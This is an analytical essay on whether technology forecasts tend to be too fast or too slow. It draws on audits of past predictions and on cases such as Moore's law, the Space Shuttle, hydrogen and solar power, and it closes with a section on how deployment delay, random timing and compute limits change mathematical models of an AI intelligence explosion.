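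The other reason is that people usually make dramatic forecasts about the technology that has been improving fastest, and some of its speed will have been luck, like the high estimate for the best-looking of the ten reactor designs. If ten technologies all improve at a true rate of 10 per cent a year, and the measured rates have a standard error of 5 percentage points, the one that looks fastest will seem to be on course for a fivefold improvement over ten years, when the true figure is 2.6. The average forecast for all ten could be right even though the forecast for that one is too high by a factor of two.

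This bias probably matters most for fast-moving technologies, since Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest also had the most variable rates of improvement from year to year. The logarithm of the cost of American milk fell by an average of 0.02 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For DNA sequencing, the figures were 0.84 and 0.83. A forecaster who extends a fast trend therefore needs a much wider range, both above and below the forecast, than one who extends a slow trend.

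### Is simplicity the fault?

Armstrong argues that simple models overshoot because they leave out relevant factors. If that were the only reason, forecasters should be able to do better by including more of them.

The obvious factor to add to a forecast of technology costs is experience. Wright's law does this by assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* compares this method with extending a trend over time and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors have the same sign and a similar size, so both tend to be too optimistic at the same time. Production often grows exponentially, which makes the two methods almost equivalent, so adding experience can improve a forecast very little even though it is a plausible cause of falling costs.

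In 2015, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (a forecasting researcher, not the Armstrong of the friction argument) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. None of the papers showed on balance that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased the error by 27 per cent on average. One likely reason is that a complex model has to estimate more quantities from the same data, so it estimates each less accurately.

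Their conclusion was probably too sweeping. Both had long argued for simple methods, and they rather generously counted a method as simple if the forecast's users could easily understand it. More complex methods have also done well in more recent competitions. A combination of a neural network and a traditional smoothing method won the 2018 competition, which had 100,000 series, and machine-learning methods took the top places in a 2020 competition to predict sales at Walmart. But those methods could learn from thousands of similar series. Someone forecasting a new technology usually has one short series, so the case for simple methods is still fairly strong there.

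None of this supports forecasting with a simple mechanism model. The review mostly compared methods that learn from past data, and even the simplest of those uses data that includes the effects of past friction. The planner who expects 800 bricks a day has no data on delays. A more complex model wouldn't necessarily help him, because he could describe every movement of the bricklayer's arm and still leave out rain. PERT networks gave optimistic dates even though they could contain thousands of activities.

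A mechanism model, however detailed, tends to overshoot because it contains no friction. A trend model overshoots if it leaves out something that will hinder growth more than it did in the past, as the population formula left out birth control. The problem is therefore the missing hindrance rather than the model's simplicity, and adding other details to either model may only make it worse.

### Moore's law

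A commenter on Armstrong's post *Against easy superintelligence* agreed that almost nothing is as easy as it looks, but offered Moore's law as a counterexample. The commenter wrote that someone who had made outlandish predictions by doubling everything every two years would mostly have been correct.

The number of transistors on a chip has stayed close to its early trend. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years for fifty years gives 77 billion, and in 2021 Apple released a chip with 57 billion. The forecast would have been about a third too high after growth of more than 20-million-fold, which is very accurate for a model whose only parameter is the doubling time.

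In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he slowed this to every two years. Anyone who had started from the 1971 chip and kept to the original rate would have expected about 45 million times as many transistors in 2021 as chips actually had. Moore had measured his first trend over only a few years, when the technology was new, and he sensibly limited the forecast to a decade and then revised it.

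Not everything stayed on trend. The clock speed of ordinary processors rose from about 100 megahertz in 1994 to nearly 4 gigahertz in 2004. Then chips became too hot to run much faster, and clock speed has not doubled since. Manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processors on one chip instead. In 2004, a forecaster could have fitted good trends to both transistor counts and clock speed, but the clock speed trend was about to end.

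The surviving trend also required more and more work. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Friction got worse, but chip companies increased their effort enough to make up for it. They had good reason to, since each expected its competitors to keep up with Moore's law. Anyone who extends a trend like this is also assuming, usually without realising it, that somebody will keep paying for the increase in effort.

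## Have past technology forecasts been too fast or too slow?

Moore's law and the population formula of 1960 are famous because the first did so well and the second did so badly, so neither shows how forecasts usually turn out. Several researchers have instead checked every forecast in a long list of old ones. Most of these audits found that fewer than half the forecasts came true. This supports the friction argument less than it seems to, because most audits record only whether a forecast was right, not whether it was too fast or too slow.

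### Did it happen by the date?

The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists grade them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and the worst included human hibernation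 and excavation with nuclear explosives.

Albright's scale doesn't record whether a forecast was too fast or too slow, but we can partly infer this from the deadline. If an innovation hadn't appeared by 2000, the forecast was too fast. If it appeared in 1975, the forecast counted as accurate, even if Kahn and Wiener had privately expected it in 1995. Forecasts on the list could therefore be marked wrong for being too fast, but hardly ever for being too slow.

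A score of 45 per cent doesn't prove an overshoot either. If a forecaster lists 100 innovations and gives each an even chance of arriving by 2000, he should expect about half of them not to arrive. Kahn and Wiener overshot because they had claimed much more than that, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that Muehlhauser translates into chances of up to 83 per cent, so they must have thought those on the main list were even more likely to arrive. Muehlhauser adds that the book is rather ambiguous about how far it was trying to predict anything.

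Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, says that projecting the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, and that the Hudson Institute did this. Electronics was the only area where the same method would have underestimated change. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field. These findings are compatible, because a forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere by 2000 was right even if computers spread much faster than the forecasters had imagined. Some of the 80 per cent may therefore have underestimated the pace of change but still been scored as correct.

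Armstrong organised two audits of the predictions for 2009 and 2019 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in a 1999 book. Volunteers rated 172 predictions for 2009, and a little over 40 per cent of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". The 105 predictions for 2019 did worse, with 24 per cent true or weakly true and about two-thirds false or weakly false. Neither audit counted how many errors were too fast and how many were too slow. But most were predictions that something would exist or be common by the given date, so a false one usually means that Kurzweil was too fast.

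In 2022 Arb Research, a small research consultancy, scored several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of those it could judge, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. The headline scores don't show whether the predictions tended to be too fast or too slow.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Wise doesn't report whether the failed predictions were too fast or too slow, but the study does provide an indirect test of the friction argument. Predictions that things would stay as they were did no better than predictions of change. If friction were strong enough to defeat most predictions of change, predictions of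 no change should have done better, unless people tended to make them about things that were about to change.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much higher success rate. They took 81 forecasts of ground warfare in about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right, and the average score was 0.76. The forecasters may have been unusually good, but the test was also easier. A technology counted even if it wasn't widely used, as long as someone in an advanced country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale, or fielded one experimentally.

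Kott and Perconti don't report whether the errors were too fast or too slow. Nearly all the forecasts were that something would exist, so most of the failures must be overshoots. A few were that something would not exist, such as a laser weapon on a ground vehicle or aircraft. These can fail only by being too slow, and an audit would need many more of them to measure undershoots properly.

### How far out was the year?

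Two audits compared the year a forecast gave with the year the event happened. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to be too slow as too fast. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project covered 310 forecasts. A forecast counted as successful if the error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years out. Kott and Perconti report that 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts.

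The grant-maker Open Philanthropy later funded a larger study. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, using the same 30 per cent rule. About 35 per cent of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37 per cent of those about technology. Again, the forecasts were equally likely to be too fast or too slow.

This is the best evidence against the friction argument in any of the audits, but it has a serious gap. Timing error can be measured only for events that happened, so the comparison of dates covers just 236 of the 423 forecasts that Mullins kept for the statistical analysis. It omits the other 187, even though predicting a technology that never appears is the most extreme form of overshoot.

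If the 236 events that happened were evenly split, 118 came early and 118 late. If all 187 remaining forecasts were also too fast, there would be 305 overshoots, or 72 per cent of the sample. The true share is probably lower, because many of the forecasts were about population or the economy, and these can fail because a number turned out either too high or too low. Still, a large majority of all the forecasts could have been overshoots even if the events that happened were evenly split.

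The expert forecasts show how misleading the timing figures can be. Nearly all of them came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. Of the 58 that Mullins analysed, 19 described events that had happened, on average about six years earlier than forecast. That average suggests the experts were too cautious, but it leaves out the other 39 events, two-thirds of the total, which hadn't happened. Some of the forecasts also seemed to describe things that already existed. One predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942.

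The table sets the audits side by side.

| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges agreed it had happened by 2000 | 45% | Not reported |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half | Not reported |
| Armstrong, for 2009 | 172 | Volunteers rated it true or weakly true | Just over 40% | Not reported |
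| Armstrong, for 2019 | 105 | The same | 24% | Not reported |
| Arb Research | Several hundred | It came true | A quarter to just under half, by author | Not reported |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system existed, with partial credit | 76% | Not reported |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Within 30% of the time forecast | 14% to 39%, by time ahead | Even |
| Mullins | 435 | The same | 35% | Even, among events that happened |

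Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, was disappointed by how little he could learn from audits like these (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Past forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and many of their forecasts were too vague to judge. The RAND study forecast "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, that could be right, slightly early or decades too early, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Audits also usually lack a baseline, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time, so nobody can tell how hard the forecasts were to get right.

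The audits support Armstrong's claim in one limited form. When people publish a list of technologies they expect by a certain date, many don't arrive by then, far more than confident forecasters expect. But the audits can't show that technology in general moves more slowly than people expect, because they include few of the technologies that surprised everyone. Cases where the forecasts were clear and the size of the error is known can help test that broader claim.

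### Space, large projects and hydrogen

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a group chaired by the vice-president offered President Nixon plans for a space station, a base on the Moon and an expedition to Mars in the 1980s. NASA's budget was already falling from its 1966 peak of about 4.4 per cent of federal spending, and by 1975 it was down to about 1 per cent. Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle, which was meant to serve the station.

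The planners expected the Shuttle to make more than 500 flights in about twelve years, or over 40 a year. It made 135 in thirty years, and never more than nine in one year. NASA estimated that each flight would cost $10.5 million in 1971 dollars, or about $57 million in 2010 dollars. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in 2011 that a flight had cost about $1.2 billion on average over the years of operation. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates NASA's error, because its estimate covered only the running costs of a flight, while theirs included everything the programme spent in those years. But even a generous correction would leave NASA's estimate several times too low.

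The two errors were closely related. Suppose the staff and buildings cost $3 billion a year however often the Shuttle flies. With 45 flights a year, that comes to $67 million a flight, and with 4.5 flights it comes to $667 million. NASA had counted on cheap flights attracting more customers, and on the extra flights making each flight cheaper still. That didn't happen, and the few flights that took place were expensive.

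Limited budgets and engineers' mistaken expectations both contributed to this, although one of Armstrong's readers blamed it all on politicians and said that we could have had cities on the Moon by 2000. The White House limited what NASA could spend on development, so NASA gave up a fully reusable design for one that was cheaper to develop and more expensive to fly. The engineers had also expected to prepare a Shuttle for its next flight in about two weeks, but the fastest they ever managed was 54 days. The loss of *Challenger* and its crew in 1986 then stopped flights for more than two and a half years.

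The forecast of frequent, cheaper flights did come true, but about four decades late and in another form, which fits Armstrong's prediction very well. In 2025, SpaceX launched its partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket more times than the Shuttle had flown in its whole career. Most of these launches carried internet satellites instead of people or parts for a station.

Spaceflight is an extreme case, but large projects in general tend to miss their targets. After his work on infrastructure, Flyvbjerg assembled a database of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 per cent met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5 per cent also met their targets for benefits.

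The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. Construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that Flyvbjerg's figures for transport projects exaggerate the problem, because he uses an early estimate and clients often change what they want before building begins. Their objection is fair against anyone who blames the builders. It matters less for forecasting, because clients' changes are also a form of friction, and anyone who relied on the early estimate was still wrong.

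A more recent example is hydrogen made without carbon emissions, by splitting water with renewable electricity. Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tracked 190 announced projects over three years and published the results in 2025. Only about 7 per cent of the capacity announced for 2023 was finished on time. Meanwhile, the total announced for 2030 nearly tripled to 422 gigawatts. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that, without a carbon price, building all of it would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments had promised.

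Companies make announcements partly to attract customers and subsidies, so an announcement isn't quite a forecast. But people do add announcements up and treat the total as a forecast. For 2023, that total would have been about fourteen times the actual figure.

### Solar power, sequencing and vaccines

Forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too slow. Rupert Way and colleagues, including Farmer from the study of 53 technologies, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that researchers use to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none was more than 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

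According to the average projection, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020. The most optimistic projection put it at $54. The actual cost was about $20. Extending the long-run trend for solar panels, a fall of about 10 per cent a year, would have given $35. That is still too high, because costs fell unusually fast between 2010 and 2020, but it is closer than any of the 2,905 projections.

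The modellers chose something more cautious than the simple trend they had available. Many of their models included a minimum cost for solar power, or a limit on how fast people could install it. Both allow for friction that the trend already included, so the modellers counted it twice. A reader who took Armstrong's argument as advice to lower every hopeful forecast would have made this error worse.

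The cost of reading a human genome fell faster still. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put it at about $95 million in 2001 and about $1,250 in late 2015. If the cost had halved every two years, at the pace of Moore's law, it would have been about $740,000 in 2015, nearly 600 times the actual figure. In 2004 the institute set a goal of a $1,000 genome within ten years, which sounded very ambitious but turned out to be about right.

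People who forecast the medical benefits had less success. When scientists announced a draft of the genome in 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the public project, wrote that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest. The medical effects came more slowly than forecast, even though the technology had advanced faster than forecast. Wise also found that, among predictions from 1890 to 1940, forecasts of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

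COVID-19 vaccines arrived about five months earlier than the median expert had forecast. The experts were already expecting a record, because the fastest anyone had developed a new vaccine until then was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. By contrast, in April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later none has been approved.

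### Are small things easier to forecast?

A popular explanation for the difference is that some technologies, such as solar panels, are small units that factories make by the million, while others, such as nuclear power stations, are large structures designed one at a time. Charlie Wilson and colleagues call the first kind "granular". In a 2020 paper in *Science*, they compared energy technologies across a very wide range of unit sizes and found that those with smaller units tended to spread faster, fall in cost faster and carry less risk for investors.

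One reason is that makers of small units get more of the experience that lowers costs under Wright's law. Suppose two technologies both become 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of the total built. Going from one unit to a million takes about twenty doublings and cuts the cost to about 1 per cent of the original, while going from one to 100 takes fewer than seven and cuts it only to 23 per cent. Makers of small units also learn faster. A factory can change its solar panels every few months, but a company that takes eight years to build a reactor has to wait years to find out whether a new design works.

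Mistakes are also less serious in a solar farm than in a reactor. A faulty panel doesn't stop the others from working, but nothing else in a reactor can go ahead if the foundations are faulty. The same is true of any project in which all the parts must be ready.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner's average cost overruns seem to fit this explanation nicely.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
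| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

However, these figures don't show that small units *beat* forecasts. An average overrun of 1 per cent means that a company planning a solar farm can predict its cost accurately, not that solar power will turn out cheaper than expected. Such low overruns can explain why forecasts for small units don't overshoot much, but they don't explain why climate modellers were wrong about solar costs by a factor of nearly four. Wilson and colleagues didn't compare technologies with forecasts either, and a forecaster who knew that small units improve quickly could correctly predict that they would.

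The audits also offer some support. Forecasts about computers scored highly in Kahn and Wiener's list, and Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about information technology an average of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why. Albright, as quoted by Kott and Perconti, suggests that steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967. If so, small, mass-produced parts may be easier to forecast because they leave a long record of prices to extend. Forecasts about them would then be less likely to be either too fast or too slow, provided that the forecaster believed the record.

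Several cases don't fit at all:

- **The Segway was small and mass-produced.** Its inventor, Dean Kamen, expected to be making 10,000 of these electric scooters a week by the end of 2002. By September 2006, when the company recalled every one it had sold, the total was about 23,500, or less than three weeks' output at the rate he had expected.
- **Electrolysers are fairly small too.** These are the devices that split water to make hydrogen, and a factory can turn them out in standard sizes, yet hydrogen has one of the worst records of all.
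- **The Human Genome Project was large.** It was supposed to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but the scientists finished it two years early and slightly under budget.
- **Information technology has no heavy construction.** Its average overrun is still as bad as that of dams, and about one IT project in six ends up far worse than that.

Repetition seems to affect overruns more than size does. The genome project was huge, but most of the work consisted of reading short pieces of DNA on similar machines again and again. Developers of a large software system, by contrast, are often writing something that nobody has written before. Roads cover a lot of ground but have modest overruns, perhaps because one mile is much like the next.

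The Segway and the electrolyser had a different problem, which was that too few people wanted to buy them. Experience makes a technology cheaper only if somebody pays for the early, expensive units. Solar power had buyers the whole time its costs were falling, because Germany and then other countries guaranteed a good price for the electricity. Governments ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the genome institute paid for research on cheaper sequencing. NASA, by contrast, had far too few missions to fill more than 40 flights a year, and the hydrogen companies had few customers willing to pay what their product cost.

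With so few cases, many features could separate the successes from the failures, and it would be easy to choose the right one in hindsight. This explanation is more useful than most because a forecaster can often check it in advance. In 2023 the International Energy Agency reported that companies had committed money to only about 4 per cent of the low-emission hydrogen production they had announced for 2030. A forecaster could see that most of the projects lacked both the money and the customers they needed, without foreseeing any particular obstacle. Committed buyers aren't enough by themselves, though. Governments and charities have spent billions of dollars trying to develop an HIV vaccine, but no candidate has succeeded so far.

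The difference may also depend on who made the forecasts. Hydrogen companies and NASA were promoting their own plans, which gave them reason to be hopeful, while independent researchers made the projections for solar power. This is probably part of the explanation, but two comparisons suggest it isn't all of it. In 2011 the US Department of Energy, which was promoting solar power, set a target for the cost of large solar plants in 2020, and the industry reached it in 2017. The International Energy Agency expected for years that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In 2009 the same agency published a plan for 100 large projects to capture and store carbon dioxide by 2020, and fewer than thirty were running by then. It therefore underestimated the growth of a technology made of identical panels and overestimated that of one made of large custom-built plants, although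 the plan was partly a statement of what ought to happen.

### The forecasts nobody counts

All of these cases are well known because the errors were large. Muehlhauser complains that people cite old forecasts that look prescient to argue that long-range forecasting is possible, and ones that failed badly to argue that it is impossible. Writers can be just as selective about the direction of the errors, choosing the Shuttle to show that forecasts overshoot or solar power to show the opposite.

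Cautious forecasts are also remembered selectively. In 1939 Fermi said that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and three years later he produced one. Writers often cite this as a case of an expert being far too slow, but when a colleague asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that he may have been right, since things with a 10 per cent chance ought to happen one time in ten, and that nobody can tell without an unbiased sample of his other predictions. If he had made twenty sound judgements like this, about two of the unlikely things would have happened, and historians would have written about those and ignored the rest.

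Few people publish forecasts of little change, such as a prediction that next year's trains will be about as fast as this year's, and those who do get little credit for being right. A list of published forecasts therefore contains too many predictions of change, some of which were published because they were surprising. The most dramatic of these will tend to disappoint, like the best-looking of the ten reactor designs, even if the factors they left out were as likely to help as to hinder.

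Omitting breakthroughs makes a forecast too slow. Suppose 55 items on Kahn and Wiener's list failed, but 55 comparable innovations that weren't on the list arrived by 2000. Someone relying on the list would have expected about the right amount of change by 2000, while being wrong about many of the specific changes. An audit of the list would still find a success rate of 45 per cent and make the forecasters look too optimistic. Such omissions can be serious. Nobody listing likely inventions in 1937, a year before the discovery of nuclear fission, could have included a nuclear reactor.

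Kott and Perconti call this the more profound limitation of their study, and say that failing to forecast a technology is just as serious as forecasting one that never appears. To measure such failures, researchers would have to work backwards from technologies that exist. They could take the most important military technologies of 2020 and search the literature of the 1990s for predictions that they would arrive by 2020. A technology that nobody had mentioned, or that everyone had expected in 2040, would count as an undershoot. This would be slow and depend on somebody's judgement of which technologies were important, but it would count the errors that existing audits miss.

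## What do frictions do in models of an intelligence explosion?

In the forecast that Armstrong doubted in 2013, Omohundro and Yudkowsky described self-improving AI in words, without an equation. As Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the mathematician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Researchers now write this feedback loop as an equation, so they can add frictions one at a time and calculate the effect of each.

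### The self-improvement equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. In their equation, *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour:

rate of change of *A* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

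The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If *β* is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of the current level.

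Now suppose AI does all the research. If better software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, *E* doubles whenever *A* does, and the equation simplifies to:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *c* is a constant. Growth speeds up if the returns ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

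Chan and colleagues take averages of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β* from earlier estimates, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. In the model, software quality becomes infinite on a particular date, as population does in the 1960 formula.

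Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because computing and physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1. They conclude that progress would be ten times faster than today about 17 months after AI can do all AI research, if *r* stays the same and no other bottleneck appears.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but these estimates are uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. Computing power was growing quickly in the years they studied, and some of the progress they credit to research may have come from the extra computing, which would make their estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

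A *λ* of 1.40 is also surprising. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that the rate less than doubles. The individual values of *λ* and *β* matter because *r* determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how fast. If *λ* were 1 and *β* were 0.72, *r* would be the same, but the date of infinity would be about 26 months away instead of 19.

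Diminishing returns would have counted as friction for someone who had only the verbal forecast. Here *β* already includes them, so the only frictions left to account for are those the equation omits. A forecaster who uses the equation and then lowers the forecast further because ideas get harder to find is counting diminishing returns twice.

### Delay

In the equation, a slightly better AI immediately starts work on a still better one. In practice, developers first have to train each new system and put it to work. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time" and thinks modellers have neglected it.

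If the generation time never changes, capability can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose each round takes three months and squares the AI's capability. Starting from 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and then passes four billion after 15 months.

Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit. But if the rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on (twelve months divided by the round number), their total length grows without limit. Capability then can't become infinite by any fixed date, however much each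 round adds.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times fell, settle into a fast exponential once those times reached their minimum, and level off as capability approached a ceiling.

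Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to the equation. In their version, the research labour available now depends on how good AI was *D* months ago, because improvements take that long to deploy, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the newest AI. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinity. The AI researchers who will work over the next *D* months are already known, so they can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of every *D* months after that.

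Growth is still faster than exponential if *r* is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by *r* every *D* months. With a three-month delay and an *r* of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, which means capability is squared. An AI that had reached a thousand times its starting capability would reach a million times its starting capability about 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after about another 6.4 months.

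The delay matters most before that stage. The table gives solutions to the equation with Li and colleagues' starting values. Their date without a delay is 16.65 months. It would be 19 months if the first doubling took 4.5 months, but they treat 4.5 months as the doubling time at the initial pace. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling takes 3.9 months.

| Capability compared with the start | No delay | Three-month delay |
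|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 16 months |
| 100 times | 14 months | 26 months |
| 1,000 times | 16 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | 17 months | Never |

Hardly anyone expected infinity, so removing it changes the forecast less than one might think from the theorem. The more useful result is that a three-month delay roughly doubles the time to a thousandfold improvement, so a model that omits only this ordinary obstacle overshoots by a lot.

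The theorem depends on the delay staying fixed and applying to all the research labour. Li and colleagues say it doesn't cover a system with an additional feedback loop that works instantly. Ord also cautions that ruling out infinity doesn't make progress manageable. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

### Random timing

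Progress may also come in separate improvements at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues model this by letting each improvement multiply capability by the same factor, with a random wait before the next one that gets shorter on average as the AI gets better. The table gives the date at which capability becomes infinite, assuming no deployment delay.

| Effect of each improvement | Average date | Range covering 90% of cases | Chance within 12 months |
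|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles capability | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies capability by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When the improvements are small, there are so many of them that good and bad luck nearly cancel out. When each one is tenfold, the first takes 15 months on average, the second 6.1 and the third 2.5, so the date depends mostly on the first wait or two. The average date is later than with smooth progress because the AI gets no better between improvements, whereas smooth progress speeds up continuously. But if the first improvement comes early, everything after it comes early too.

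Large steps therefore delay the explosion on average but also make a very early one more likely, much as an unknown growth rate does. A forecaster who allowed for friction only by moving the date back from 17 months to 25 would miss the one in five chance that the explosion arrives within a year.

That early chance depends heavily on how Li and colleagues calibrated the model, as they acknowledge. They gave every step size the same average number of doublings per month at the start, which means one tenfold step every 15 months. They could instead have matched the average percentage gain. A tenfold step is a 900 per cent gain, so it would have to be much rarer, with an average first wait of about 58 months. Tenfold steps would still delay the explosion on average, to about 99 months, but the chance of one within a year would fall from 20 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

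Li and colleagues also prove that randomness has no effect on whether the explosion happens in their model. The explosion is certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the size of the steps. This result doesn't test Armstrong's claim that surprises tend to break feedback loops, because every surprise in the model is an improvement that comes sooner or later than expected. Nothing in the model resembles the xenon at Hanford. It also leaves out setbacks that make the AI worse, and large setbacks can make a loop shrink even when its average growth is positive.

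The numbers are meant as illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is, and it isn't even clear what should count as one.

Uncertainty about *r* probably matters more than luck in the timing. Li and colleagues give an example in which *r* has a 90 per cent chance of being between 0.73 and 2.09, one of the intervals that Ho and Whitfill estimated, and a 74 per cent chance of being above 1. If *r* is above 1, an explosion is certain and the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. These long waits happen when *r* is only just above 1, because growth then speeds up very slowly. They are common enough to make the average wait infinite.

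Overall, the example gives a 63 per cent chance of an explosion within five years of full automation, before allowing for delay or bottlenecks. A forecaster who used only the central value of *r* would be certain of one within 17 months.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If software improves much faster than anyone can build data centres, a growing number of AI researchers will have to share a nearly fixed amount of computing power. Whether this stops the explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

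Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

As in Jones and Tonetti's model, an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output. At 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original output. Once research is close to its ceiling, additional labour barely speeds it up and ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows even if *r* looked comfortably high. With an elasticity above 1, research eventually depends almost entirely on labour, so the condition for an explosion is unchanged and the shortage of compute only delays it.

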